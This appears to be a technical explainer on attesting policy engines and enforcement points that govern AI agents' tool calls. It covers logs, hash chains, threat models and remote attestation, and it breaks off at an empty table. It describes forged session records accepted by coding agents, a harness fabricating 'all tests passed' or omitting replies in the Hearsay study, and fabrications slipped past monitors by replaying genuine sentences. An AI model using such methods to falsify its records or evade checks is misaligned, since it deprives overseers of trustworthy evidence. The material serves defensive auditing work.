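# Attestation of policy enforcement points

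## Policy engines, enforcement points and the records they leave

A policy enforcement point is the part of a computer system that lets a request through or blocks it. It usually gets the decision from a policy engine, which compares the request with a written policy and returns allow or deny. Attestation of policy enforcement points gives an outsider, such as an auditor, customer or regulator, evidence that the engine made a given decision and that no compromised component forged the record of it.

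Arrangements like this have guarded files and networks for decades, and they now also restrict what AI agents can do. An agent is a program, usually driven by a language model, that acts by making tool calls, such as running a database query, sending an email or moving money. The organisation that runs the agent, called the operator, normally also runs the engine and the enforcement point, and keeps the logs. An outsider examining the operator therefore depends on the operator to say what the agent was allowed to do.

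Logging rules don't solve this problem. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to allow the automatic recording of events, but Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that the Act doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim. The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that an attacker who takes over an agent could erase the evidence of the takeover, and it cites a US government cybersecurity centre's call for logs that resist tampering by the agent systems themselves.

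### One refund from start to finish

In this invented example, a shop runs a support agent that can issue refunds through another company's payments service. The shop's policy, R-4, allows refunds of up to 200 euros and requires a named approver for larger ones. A customer reports a broken kettle set, and the agent requests a refund of 180 euros on order 7731.

The agent's call goes first to the enforcement point. In this shop that is a sidecar, a helper process that runs beside the agent and handles its network traffic. The sidecar holds the call and sends the policy engine a description of it: refund, order 7731, 180 euros, no approver. The engine applies R-4, finds that 180 is under the limit, and returns allow. The sidecar then forwards the call, and the payments service moves the money. Each component can record its step.

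| Component | Who runs it | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Support agent | The shop | An entry in its own log: it asked for a refund of 180 euros on order 7731 |
| Enforcement point (sidecar) | The shop | A request log: the call arrived, the engine answered allow, the call went out |
| Policy engine | The shop | A decision record: the request, the policy version, the answer |
| Payments service | Another company | An entry in its own ledger: 180 euros paid back on order 7731 |

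The middle column matters most. Zhao argues that whether anyone can trust a record depends on who wrote it and who could change it. Three of these four records belong to the shop, so the shop, or an intruder with its administrator password, could alter all three and keep them consistent with each other.

A working engine does more than compare 180 with 200. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes the engine of Oathpost, a governance layer for agents. The engine first checks that its parts hold the same version of the policy. It reads counters, such as how often the agent has repeated a call, and looks up the tool in a registry. Two separate programs then evaluate the policy and must agree on every rule. After that, the engine checks for human approvals and for "kill switches" that stop an agent at once, and writes the decision record to a database before it answers. If any step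 fails, the caller gets an error and no decision. Several published systems instead answer first and write the record a little later, so a crash in between can leave a refund with no record.

### Who decides, who enforces, and what makes a check trustworthy

The names for these roles come from access-control standards. The best-known version is in *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, 2020), published by the US standards agency NIST. Zero trust means that the system checks every request and doesn't trust one more because it came from inside the company network. In NIST's model, a "policy decision point" has two parts. The policy engine "makes and logs the decision", and a policy administrator carries it out by telling the enforcement point to open or close the connection. The enforcement point is in the path between the requester and the resource. Some products, including Oathpost, more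 or less, merge the engine and administrator into a single service, and the name "policy engine" is commonly used for the merged component too.

In this scheme, the component that makes each decision also records it. That is sensible if the worry is an intruder on the network. NIST also considers the worse case, in which an administrator changes the engine's rules without approval, and its remedy is to log and audit configuration changes. That may be enough for a reviewer inside the organisation, but an outside reviewer would have to trust the configuration log for the same reasons as the decision log.

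The zero trust scheme builds on an older idea. In the early 1970s, people planning shared military computers worried about legitimate users turning hostile. They proposed a *reference monitor*, a single mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to access another program, a file or a device against a list of permitted accesses. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, it must be invoked for every access, even by privileged code, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The first two conditions depend on the third, because nobody can be sure that a mechanism is tamper-proof and always invoked without being able to examine all of it. One mainframe operating system of the period had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, too many to examine this thoroughly.

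Sidecars are the modern attempt at the same thing. NIST's *ABAC for Microservices-Based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (2021) covers applications made of many small services that call each other over a network. (ABAC is attribute-based access control, where rules refer to properties of the user, the resource and the circumstances.) The paper gives practical reasons for putting enforcement in a sidecar rather than in the application's code. Operators can update the sidecar without touching the application, policy changes take effect almost at once, and a central security team can set rules for every service in the organisation. The sidecar also shares a network address and routing rules with the application beside it, so it can take control of all the traffic in and out.

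NIST goes further and argues that such a proxy is a reference monitor because all traffic passes through it, it is a separate program that the application cannot modify, and engineers can verify its behaviour with test and live requests. That argument is decent against a misbehaving application but much weaker against the operator, because the central control that lets a security team push a new policy in seconds lets a dishonest or hacked administrator do the same. NIST also replaces the condition that a reference monitor be "small enough to test completely" with "verified and tested to be correct", although a general-purpose network proxy is not a small program.

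For agents, the natural place to enforce policy is the tool call. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe this as a move from access control, which governs what data a program may reach, to action control, which governs what it may do at the moment it acts. The check can run in a sidecar, in a gateway shared by many agents, or in a library inside the agent's own program, the arrangement Shaw tests. A library is the easiest to install, but it runs in the same process as the code it is supposed to restrain, so anyone who can run code in that process can probably bypass it.

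### What an ordinary decision log contains

Open Policy Agent, or OPA, is a widely used open-source policy engine, and its log format is a fair sample of normal practice. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs*, a page of the project's documentation, lists the fields. In that format the shop's record of the refund would look roughly like this (the values are invented):

```json
{
  "labels": {"app": "refund-engine", "id": "engine-2"},
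  "decision_id": "d-90412",
  "bundles": {"refunds": {"revision": "R-4/2026-11-02"}},
  "path": "refunds/allow",
  "input": {"action": "refund", "order": 7731,
            "amount_eur": 180, "approver": null},
  "result": true,
  "requested_by": "10.0.3.17:51422",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:30:04Z"
}
```

The labels identify which running copy of the engine made the decision. "Bundles" are the packages in which OPA receives its policies, and the revision identifies the version in force. The path identifies the rule the caller queried, the input is the request as the engine received it, and the result is the engine's decision. OPA can also store the results of lookups that might return something different next time, such as a call to another web service, so that somebody can later replay the decision and check whether the same policy gives the same result. If the stored lookup results make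 an entry too large to upload, OPA drops them.

This record is good for debugging, but by design it has gaps that matter to a sceptical outsider. The documented fields include no signature, and the revision is a text label that doesn't prove which rules the engine had in memory. Because requests contain passwords and personal data, operators can write masking rules that erase or overwrite parts of the input and the result before upload. OPA lists which fields it erased or changed, but the log no longer holds the original values. Operators can also write drop rules that keep whole classes of decision out of the log. OPA uploads entries in periodic batches and discards some if they arrive faster than a limit the operator can set. Since a missing or altered entry can have any of these legitimate causes, someone who removes or alters entries to hide something can more easily pass it off as routine.

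### Hashes, signatures, chains and trees

Nearly every remedy for these gaps uses the same four tools.

A *hash function* turns any piece of data into a short fixed-length fingerprint. With SHA-256, a standard hash function, "hello" gives a value that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" gives one that begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so a matching hash is good evidence of matching data. Reordering a record's fields changes its hash, so systems write each record in a fixed standard form before hashing it.

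A *digital signature* ties data to a key. The signer has a private key, which stays secret, and a public key, which anyone can have. RSA, a common scheme, works even with tiny numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the refund record hashes to 5. The signer raises 5 to the 7th power and divides by 33, and the remainder, 14, is the signature. To check it, anyone can raise 14 to the 3rd power and divide by 33, which leaves 5, the hash of the record. If a forger changes 180 euros to 1,800 and the hash becomes 9, the signature still gives 5 and the check fails. Real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, because anyone can factor 33 and work out the private key. A signature proves that someone with the private key signed exactly this data, but not that the data is true.

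A *hash chain* protects the order and content of a whole log. Each entry's hash covers the entry and the hash before it. Shaw gives the rule in the form

hᵢ = SHA-256(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ eᵢ)

where eᵢ is the i-th entry in standard form, ‖ means "followed by", and h₀ is a fixed starting value. Say the shop's log holds three refunds, of 40, 180 and 95 euros. If someone edits the 180, then h₂ no longer fits, and neither does h₃, which depends on it. But an intruder who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute h₂ and h₃, and the chain will look fine. The edit shows only if somebody else has kept the old h₃. Cutting entries off the end is easier still: remove the 95-euro refund and the two entries that remain form a valid chain.

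A *Merkle tree* combines hashes in pairs. For four records with hashes a, b, c and d, hashing a and b together gives p, hashing c and d together gives q, and hashing p and q together gives the root. To show that the third record belongs under that root, the log's keeper supplies the record, d and p. The checker hashes the record to get c, hashes c with d to get q, hashes p with q, and compares the result with the root. This proof needs two extra hashes for four records and about twenty for a million, whereas in a plain chain the checker has to recompute every later link. Oathpost uses a chain for the running log and signed Merkle roots over stretches of it.

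### Four separate claims

Suppose the shop now gives an auditor a signed record of the 180-euro refund and says that its agent "operates under cryptographically verified policy". The shop could be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

An auditor can use the public key to check in a millisecond that the engine's key signed a record. But the check would also pass if a thief had copied the private key and signed the record with it, or if an administrator had fed the signing program a made-up decision.

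*The approved engine and policy were running.* If someone had raised the limit in R-4 from 200 to 2,000 euros for one afternoon, the engine would have gone on signing with its genuine key, and every signature would verify. Ruling this out takes remote attestation, in which a machine gives a distant party signed evidence of the software it is running. Even that evidence does not show what the software went on to do. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) makes this point about workload identity, the credentials that cloud systems issue to running programs after checking them: such a credential "authenticates the container and not the content".

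*The action carried out was the one decided.* Suppose the engine approves 180 euros, and a compromised sidecar sends 810 to the payments service. The decision record correctly shows 180, but the customer's bank statement shows 810. Mismatches also occur without an attacker. Shaw made the engine and its supporting services fail in various ways during 70 test runs with 155,946 requests. In 287 cases the log held a decision that never reached the caller, and another 4,548 decisions arrived after the two-second deadline at which Oathpost's client library stops waiting. In a shop whose client refuses a call when it gets no answer in time, those would be recorded decisions about refunds that were never sent. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) proposes adding to each decision record a report from the enforcement points on whether they carried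 out the decision. This helps with crashes but does little about the compromised sidecar, which would be writing the report.

The claim that no action skipped the engine is about completeness, and it can be false even when every record in the shop's log is genuine. If the agent, or a person with its password, can reach the payments service directly, a refund on order 7732 can go through with no decision and no record to sign or chain. The only trace of that refund is in the payments company's ledger.

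## Deciding which forgeries the proof must rule out

Any proof about the shop's refunds depends on trusting somebody. If the agent, the engine, the log and the payments company were all part of a fraud, no signature or hash would reveal it. The first step is therefore to write a *threat model*, which lists the parties that might be dishonest or hacked and what each could then falsify.

Five kinds of false record matter here:

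- An *invented approval* is a record of a permission that nobody gave, such as a manager's consent to a refund of 900 euros.
- An *omitted action* is a refund that went out and left no record.
- *Changed arguments* are details, such as the amount, that differ between the decision and the action.
- A *replayed or backdated record* is an old approval that somebody presents as new, or a new record with an old date.
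- A *split history* is two versions of one log, each consistent in itself, which the log's keeper shows to different readers.

Software engineers have done this exercise for Sigstore, a service that lets programmers sign the software they publish. Sigstore's *Threat Model* lists, component by component, what an attacker in control would gain and who might notice. An attacker who controls the log of certificates can show different entries to different users, although independent monitors may notice. One who controls the log and all its monitors can do this without raising an alarm, while one who controls only the monitors gains nothing. So it matters which components one attacker could take over together. In the shop, one administrator password opens the sidecar, the engine and the log, so an outsider should probably count those three as a single party.

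The table applies the same exercise to the shop. The *harness* is the code around the model that makes its tool calls and records what happened. A *checkpoint* is a signed summary of a log at one moment, held by someone other than the log's writer.

| Compromised component | False record it can produce | What would expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and its harness | An approval that nobody gave | A separate server's record of approvals, with order and amount |
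| Agent and its harness | A log with an action missing | A log kept outside the harness |
| Sidecar | A record of 180 euros for a refund of 1,800 | The payments company's ledger, compared by amount |
| Sidecar | No record of a refund sent without asking the engine | The payments company's ledger |
| Sidecar | One approval used for two refunds | A check that each decision number matches only one payment |
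| Policy engine | An "allow" that the policy forbids | Running the policy again on the recorded request |
| Policy engine | An "allow" for a misdescribed request | A copy of the request from another writer |
| Holder of the signing key | A decision that the engine never made | The lack of a match in a log that the key holder can't write to |
| Holder of the signing key | A record with a false date | The time at which an outside log received it |
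| Host system | Anything that the programs running on it could produce | Remote attestation of software in protected memory, or an outside ledger |
| Log store | Edited, reordered or missing entries | A checkpoint |
| Log store | A split history | Readers who compare their checkpoints |
| Operator | All of the above, made to agree with each other | Receipts signed by the payments service |

### How far each defence reaches

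An agent's own record of what it did is unreliable evidence. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared coding agents with operating systems and found that the agent writes the transcript of its actions and can rewrite it. They tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI by placing a forged record in a saved session. When the session resumed, all three loaded the record as a message from the user. All three also accepted whatever time a tool gave them. The researchers don't class this as an exploit, since it requires write access to the user's files, but the people with that access are the ones an auditor has to worry about. In the shop, a forged message could make it look as if a manager had agreed to a 900-euro refund. The agent would then name her as the approver, and the engine would return a genuine "allow" based on a false fact.

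Zhao describes a similar case, also invented, in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. For one email, the agent's chat interface logged a confirmation under an employee's account, but the authorization server, a separate service that issues permissions, had no permission on file. Zhao counts this as a violation of the firm's policy if the server's log is complete. The chat interface's log entry shows only that the interface recorded a confirmation. The policy requires a permission that names the recipient and the hash of the attachment, so the agent can't use it for a different document.

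A compromised policy engine could allow a 900-euro request with no approver and still record the correct policy version. A third party could catch this by running the policy again, as *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) proposes, but this works only if the recorded inputs are accurate. If the engine recorded the amount as 180 euros, the rerun would also return "allow", so the proposed design takes its facts from outside sources that sign them. NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* adds that a compromised policy administrator, the part that carries out the engine's decisions, could open access that the engine never approved. The engine's log could then be an accurate record of its decisions and still not show the access that was opened.

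A thief with the signing key can sign invented decisions and put any date on them. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes limiting the damage by sending signed records to a public transparency log, an append-only log that can prove that an entry is included and that nobody has rewritten its history. The log stamps each record with its arrival time, and after a theft, checkers use that time instead of the date inside the record. Figuera designed the scheme for the keys of outside services, but it would also work for an engine's key.

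Suppose a thief takes the key on 3 November and the shop revokes it from 10 November. A forged record dated 20 October fails if it reaches the log on 12 November but passes if it arrives on 8 November, so the thief still has a week to log forgeries that pass. The proof now also depends on the log's clock. According to Sigstore's analysis, an attacker who controls its signature log can change timestamps so that signatures made outside the permitted period look valid.

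Replays are hard to rule out because the original record was genuine. Figuera treats two receipts as one event if they have the same key, agent token, action, input hash, output hash and time to the second. A copy signed again with a later time would count as a new event. For refunds, it is simpler to number each decision and have the payments service refuse any number it has already received.

The host, meaning the machine and operating system the engine runs on, can normally read and change the engine's memory, so it can forge whatever the engine can. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) presents Omega, a platform that runs OPA outside the agent and builds log entries in hardware-protected memory. Users can then check by remote attestation that a log came from a genuine Omega system. On an ordinary machine, nobody can vouch for entries written after an attacker has taken over the host,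 a limitation that Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) concede about their own logging system in *Agent Flight Recorder*.

Log stores have much better defences. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, defines a test in which the attacker receives the whole log and may change, insert, delete, reorder or cut off entries. The attacker wins if the altered log still matches a signed final hash kept elsewhere, which should be very unlikely with a sound hash function. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) applies the idea to coding agents. The broker that carries out an agent's operations returns the hash and signature of each record as a receipt, and anyone who kept the last receipt can tell if the end of the log is missing.

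These results cover only what happens to a record after it is written. *AuthGuard-R* states that its test assumes the gate creates records correctly, and that passing the test doesn't show that the gate logged every event.

### A refund of 1,800 euros recorded as 180

Suppose order 7731 came to 2,400 euros in all, and the broken kettle set accounts for 180 of that. The agent asks for a refund of 180 euros. The engine applies R-4, allows it, and signs its decision record. The compromised sidecar then sends the payments service a refund of 1,800 euros and writes this record (the hash and signature are shortened):

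```json
{
  "type": "enforcement",
  "decision_id": "d-90412",
  "policy": "R-4/2026-11-02",
  "decision": "allow",
  "sent": {"action": "refund", "order": 7731, "amount_eur": 180},
  "status": "paid",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T09:30:05Z",
  "prev_hash": "b81c...",
  "signature": "4e07..."
}
```

Every check that an auditor can make inside the shop succeeds. The record has all its fields, in the standard form. Its signature verifies, because the sidecar signed these bytes with its own key. Its hash is consistent with the entries on either side. The engine's log contains decision d-90412 with the engine's valid signature and the same amount, and running R-4 again on 180 euros gives "allow". But the amount after "sent" is false, and the customer has received 1,620 euros too much.

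Attesting the engine more strictly or protecting its key better wouldn't help, since the engine worked correctly and its record is true. The evidence against the sidecar is in the payments company's ledger, which lists 1,800 euros for order 7731. The auditor has to compare the amounts, because counting the refunds would show one on each side and no discrepancy.

A payments service that could check the decision itself might stop the refund before it went out. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a system for controlling what agents execute, puts a hash of the requested action into each decision record. If the payments service received the engine's signed record and hashed the request it had been sent, it could refuse the refund, because a request for 1,800 euros would produce a different hash from one for 180. If the sidecar alone makes the comparison, the hash adds no protection in this case.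 Faramesh's guarantee against altered records holds only within its trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for a security claim to hold.

The shop itself might be dishonest and make its own logs agree. Figuera designs for this case by assuming an attacker who controls the agent, the machine it runs on, the network path and all the operator's monitoring, but not the signing keys of the services that the agent calls. Each service signs a *receipt* for what it received and publishes it, encrypted so that only the agent's owner can read it. The receipt contains a hash of the request, not the request itself. Someone who hashed the supposed 180-euro request would find that the result doesn't match the hash in the receipt.

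Receipts have their own gaps. A service could collude with the operator. The public log might return ten receipts when it holds twenty, and all ten would verify. An agent that acts without calling any participating service produces no receipts. That is currently true of practically every agent, since Figuera puts adoption by services in 2026 at zero.

### The Hearsay experiment

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested how much a hash chain helps when the program writing the log is the one producing false entries. They added a hash chain to the record kept by the harness of aider, a coding agent, and altered the harness to write false entries as it ran. In 14 runs, the harness left out the model's reply. In another 14, it added a paragraph that the model never produced, reporting that all the tests had passed.

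Meanwhile, a separate process kept a ledger outside the harness, recording all traffic between the harness and the model, every program the harness started, and every file that changed. After each run, one check looked for items in the ledger that were missing from the harness's record, and another looked for the reverse.

| Check | 14 omissions | 14 fabrications |
|---|---|---|
| The harness's own hash chain | 0 found | 0 found |
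| Comparison with the outside ledger | 14 found | 14 found |

Neither comparison flagged any of the 28 unaltered aider records. In the first version of the test, the harness had a database login that let it add rows to the ledger, though it never did. The researchers repeated the 28 runs with separate logins and with the logging proxy as the harness's only route to the network, and got the same counts.

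The result follows from how a hash chain works. If the harness writes a false entry in place of the true one, it hashes the false entry, and the auditor, who receives that same entry, computes the same hash. If the harness omits an entry, it chains the next entry to the one before the gap, and the chain still verifies. Signing the chain or lodging checkpoints with an outsider would only preserve the false version more securely. Zhao proves, under stated assumptions, that no such seal can show that a self-written log is complete.

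A careful reading of the record cannot replace a second account of the run. Dai and colleagues had two language models judge whether each record was faithful to its run. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 7 of the 14 records with omissions as unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro flagged 8 of the 14 with omissions and 11 of 14 faithful ones. Claude flagged all 14 fabrications, probably because the added paragraph described a test run for which the record held no output.

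Records can also be false without an attacker. The researchers ran SWE-agent, another coding agent, unmodified 28 times with a GPT-5.5 model. The saved records were missing 37 of the model's 412 tool calls. Most were lost when the model sent several calls in one reply, which the harness rejected without recording the calls or the rejection. The researchers also had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, and had a model from another company repeat the work. They found no framework that keeps a record an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

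One follow-up resembles the altered refund. In 14 runs, the researchers made any failed test appear as a pass to both the model and the record. The false line also entered the ledger, which copies whatever the model receives. But the ledger also held the test program's exit code, a number that shows whether the program succeeded or failed. The exit code exposed all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, with no alarms on 14 normal runs. A log of the agent's conversation would likewise fail to expose the shop's sidecar, since it would show 180 euros throughout.

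The 28-out-of-28 result covers only one harness, two kinds of falsehood that the researchers chose, and coding tasks of at most seven minutes. The comparison found 109 of 115 altered records in one wider set and 64 of 66 in another. When a model that knew the rules tried to get fabrications past it, all 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence succeeded. Reusing a sentence this way is a replay, and the repair is similar to the one for refunds, in that each ledger entry may be used to verify only one entry in the record. The repaired check caught all 50 attempts in the second round.

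The study had no policy engine, no signed decisions and no outside company moving money. Its ledger would show that a program ran and whether it reported success, but might not show how many euros a payments service sent. The study also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. The researchers could partly test this because the model's provider keeps its own copies of calls. They retrieved all 708 copies for 84 runs, and each matched the ledger byte for byte. With two other coding agents, the provider returned copies of only about three quarters of the calls.

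### Choosing the threat model

The threat model depends on who will read the proof and which parties that reader distrusts. The proof cannot rely on any record that a distrusted party could have written, changed or signed, and parties that share an administrator count as one. The remaining records must be enough to prove the claim.

If the reader is the shop's own security team and it distrusts only the agent, most of the records still count as evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues consider hash chains on write-once storage sufficient for internal audits. Proof is harder if the shop and the payments company are in dispute over the 1,800 euros, because each distrusts the other and the payments ledger is then only one side's account. If the two had agreed in advance on a neutral log or timestamping service, Bindschaedler and colleagues would often use that; otherwise they favour publishing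 hashes of the log on a public blockchain. Either method can show what each side had written by a certain date, but not which side's account is true.

A regulator who distrusts the shop has to disregard three of the four records of the refund. The fourth, the payments ledger, shows that 1,800 euros went out, but not whether the engine had allowed 180 euros, 1,800 euros or nothing. To use the engine's record, the regulator needs evidence about the engine that doesn't depend on trusting the shop.

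## Attesting the policy engine and the policy it has loaded

Remote attestation can supply that evidence. A security chip or the processor itself signs a statement about the software the machine has loaded. If the hardware works as designed, the shop can't extract the signing key or put false measurements in the statement. The regulator still has to know what the statement should contain for an approved engine. It also has to know whether the statement is still true an hour later, which is harder because operators often change an engine's policy while it runs.

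### One round of attestation

The usual names for the parties come from RFC 9334, a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force. In it, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, define these roles, among others:

| Role | What it does | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces signed evidence about itself | The machine that runs the policy engine |
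| Endorser | Vouches for the hardware that signs | The chip maker |
| Reference value provider | States what the measurements should be | The engine's developers, and whoever approved R-4 |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence and issues a result | A program that the regulator runs or trusts |
| Relying party | Acts on the result | The regulator |

One round goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the engine's machine a *nonce*, a fresh random number, say 5531.
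2. The machine retrieves its *measurements*, which are hashes of code and configuration that it took while loading them.
3. The hardware puts the measurements and the nonce into an *attestation report* and signs it.
4. The verifier checks the signature against the chip maker's certificate, checks that the nonce is 5531, and compares the measurements with the *reference values*, the ones that approved software should produce.
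5. The verifier sends a signed result to the relying party, either a plain yes or no or a longer list of facts.

The shop can also collect the result and show it to anyone who asks, as a traveller shows a passport. This is fine as long as the shop doesn't run the verifier. The payments company could also be a relying party. RFC 9334 gives an example of a bank system that refuses to deal with a machine not known to be in a good state.

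The nonce prevents the shop from sending last month's report, but it proves only that the hardware signed the report after the verifier chose the nonce. The measurements in the report may date from startup, weeks earlier. Birkholz and colleagues point out that the machine's state can also change immediately after the signature.

### How a register records a startup

Security hardware has little storage, so it combines many measurements in a *register*, a small protected memory cell. Software can't write a value of its choice there. It can only "extend" the register, and the hardware then computes

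new = H(old ‖ measurement)

where H is a hash function. This is the rule of the hash chain again, except that the hardware keeps the latest value out of the operator's reach.

The toy hash function in this example joins the old value and the measurement into one four-digit number, divides it by 97 and keeps the remainder. The register on the shop's machine starts at 00.

| Component loaded | Measurement | Calculation | Register |
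|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 41 | 0041 ÷ 97 leaves 41 | 41 |
| Operating system | 12 | 4112 ÷ 97 leaves 38 | 38 |
| Policy engine | 68 | 3868 ÷ 97 leaves 85 | 85 |
| Policy bundle R-4 | 25 | 8525 ÷ 97 leaves 86 | 86 |

Suppose someone edits one line of the bundle to raise the limit from 200 to 2,000 euros, which changes the bundle's measurement from 25 to 73. The last step becomes 8573 ÷ 97, which leaves a remainder of 37, so a verifier that expects 86 rejects the machine.

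With this toy function, an intruder could restore the value to 86 by loading one more file with the measurement 72, because 3772 ÷ 97 leaves a remainder of 86. With SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find such a file.

In a *measured boot*, each component measures the next one before starting it. A tampered operating system therefore can't keep its hash out of the register, because the hash is recorded before the system's first instruction runs. Nothing measures the first component, called the root of trust, so the verifier has to trust the chip maker that it is sound.

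The best-known chip with such registers is the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), whose signed report is called a quote. A TPM relies on other components to take measurements and send it the values, so firmware controlled by an attacker could send it the hashes of a clean system.

### What the measurements have to cover

For the refund engine, an auditor might think first of the policy file. In Rego, OPA's policy language, R-4 could look like this:

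```rego
package refunds

default allow := false

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.amount_eur <= data.limits.no_approver
}

allow if {
    input.action == "refund"
    input.approver != null
}
```

The number 200 doesn't appear anywhere in it. The policy reads the limit from a separate data file, so somebody can raise the limit to 2,000 euros and leave the policy file's hash exactly as the auditor expects. The attestation has to cover at least four things, besides the system underneath them:

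- The engine's program file.
- Its configuration, which determines where it fetches policies, whose signature it requires on them, and which decisions it leaves out of the log.
- The policy.
- The data that the policy reads.

OPA provides most of what the last two need. According to Open Policy Agent's *Bundles*, a signed bundle lists a hash for each of its policy and data files, and the engine activates the bundle only if the signature and all the hashes are correct. Those hashes are much better evidence of what the engine has loaded than the revision label in OPA's ordinary log. OPA also accepts "delta bundles", which change data without resending everything, but they can't be signed, so a shop that wants a signature on every change to the refund limit can't use them.

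Data can also go unmeasured because of how it reaches the engine. Edgeless Systems, which makes a product for attested containers called Contrast, warns that Contrast doesn't check the integrity of files that Kubernetes mounts into a container from its stores of settings and passwords. (A container is a program packaged with the files it needs, and Kubernetes manages containers across many machines.) If the shop kept its refund limit in such a file, the attestation report would look the same whether the limit was 200 or 2,000. And if the policy queries a web service during a decision, no earlier measurement can cover the answer, so the engine has to record it.

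### Reference values and reproducible builds

Suppose the report gives 68 as the engine's hash. The regulator needs to know that 68 is the hash of the approved engine. If the shop supplied the approved engine's hash, the regulator has learned only that the shop runs the program it chose.

The solution is to publish the source code and let the regulator, or someone the regulator trusts, compile it and hash the result. This often fails because many build tools write the current time or the name of the working folder into the compiled program, or process files in whatever order the disk returns them. Two people can therefore compile the same source and get different hashes, and neither can tell whether the difference is harmless or caused by a backdoor.

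A *reproducible build* removes these variations. The developers fix the versions of the compiler and every library, set timestamps to an agreed value and sort the files, so that anyone who follows the instructions gets the same program bit for bit. Without a reproducible build, an outsider can't compute reference values and has to accept the ones the vendor signs. Even with one, a backdoor inserted by a compiler that everyone uses would appear in every copy.

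Policies must be hashed with the same care. When OPA hashes a JSON or YAML data file for a signed bundle, it first sorts the fields, so spacing and field order don't affect the hash. It hashes policy files byte by byte, so adding a comment changes the hash. The hash of a policy in a running system can be even harder to predict. Ramasubramanian (2021) notes in *selinux* that a verifier for SELinux, the access-control system built into Linux, would have to load the expected policy into an identical kernel on a clean machine and hash it there.

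Contrast users who don't rebuild anything end up trusting the command-line tool they download. Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast* explains that this tool contains the reference values for the product's central verifier. Anyone who could replace the tool could also replace those values, so users have to verify the tool first.

A measurement identifies the code that was loaded, but it doesn't show that the code is free of bugs or that nobody has taken it over since. If a malformed refund request lets an attacker take control of the engine's memory, the register still holds 86.

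In 2004 Sailer and colleagues at IBM extended measured boot to the programs that Linux loads after startup, and in a companion paper they used the measurements to decide whether a remote computer may connect to a company's network. The same year, Haldar, Chandra and Franz argued in *Semantic Remote Attestation* that little can be learned about a program's behaviour from its hash. They proposed that a trusted layer, such as the Java virtual machine, should check a program's properties and attest those instead. Most products still attest hashes, probably because hashing works on any program, unlike checking properties.

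### Policies that change after the measurement

Operators like policy engines partly because they can change the rules without restarting anything. Open Policy Agent's sample configuration has the engine poll for a new bundle every 10 to 20 seconds, and the engine enforces each new bundle as soon as it receives it.

Suppose the shop's machine starts at 08:00 with R-4, and the hardware measures everything. At 13:00 an administrator publishes a bundle with a limit of 2,000 euros, and the engine begins allowing refunds of 1,900 euros without an approver. At 15:00 the regulator asks for a report with a fresh nonce. The signature is valid, and the measurements match the reference values because they were taken at 08:00. At 17:00 the administrator restores the old bundle.

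Requiring signed bundles helps if someone other than the administrator holds the signing key. But OPA's documented checks don't include the signing date, so a person who controls the bundle server could restore an old, validly signed policy with a looser limit. *PS-UIE* (2026), a design for checking programs inside protected virtual machines, addresses this by putting an epoch number in each signed policy package so that its monitor can reject a stale one.

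Repeating the measurement on a timer doesn't solve the problem either. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for Arm's TrustZone hardware, rehashes long-running components after a set interval. If that interval is an hour, it can miss a policy loaded at 13:05 and removed at 13:50. PDRIMA also hashes only the static parts of a program, so it probably wouldn't measure a policy in working memory, however short the interval.

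Some hardware lets software extend certain registers after startup. Ortiz (2024), in *tsm*, lists Intel's TDX, Arm's CCA and the RISC-V design CoVE, and the Linux kernel (2025) has made Intel's registers available to programs as files since version 6.16. Before using each new bundle, the engine would extend the register with it. In the toy arithmetic, the register stands at 86 in the morning. The 13:00 bundle makes it 40, because 8673 ÷ 97 leaves 40. Restoring R-4 at 17:00 makes it 48, because 4025 ÷ 97 leaves 48, so the register doesn't return to 86 even though R-4 is back in force.

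The verifier also needs the list of measurements in order, here 41, 12, 68, 25, 73, 25, to recompute the 48. The shop can keep that list itself, since a list without the 73 wouldn't produce 48.

Linux already does something similar for SELinux. Ramasubramanian's code hashes the policy each time it changes and adds the hash to the kernel's measurement log. Each entry has a unique name that includes the time, because the kernel would otherwise skip a policy it had measured before. Paul Moore, who maintains SELinux, approved the change but worried that someone could bypass a measurement by tampering with the clock. The code measures the policy after loading it, and if it can't read the policy, it reports an error and carries on. A refund engine should be stricter and refuse any bundle it has failed to measure.

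OPA's documented steps for activating a bundle don't include extending a register. The shop would have to add code to do this, and the modified engine would need its own reference value.

The shop can instead fix the policy at launch and start a new machine whenever the policy changes. This is the easiest arrangement to audit, because one report covers one policy for the machine's whole life. It suits a limit that changes twice a year, but not a list of blocked customers that changes every minute. Each restart must also include a measurement of what the engine loaded, because OPA with local bundle storage turned on falls back on the last stored bundle when it can't reach the server.

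The engine can hash the policy and data it is using and write the hash into each decision record. The 1,900-euro approvals would then contain a hash that the regulator doesn't recognise. Of these methods, only this one links a policy to an individual refund. The hash is useful only if attestation has already established which engine wrote the records.

| Remedy | What the regulator can establish | Main weakness |
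|---|---|---|
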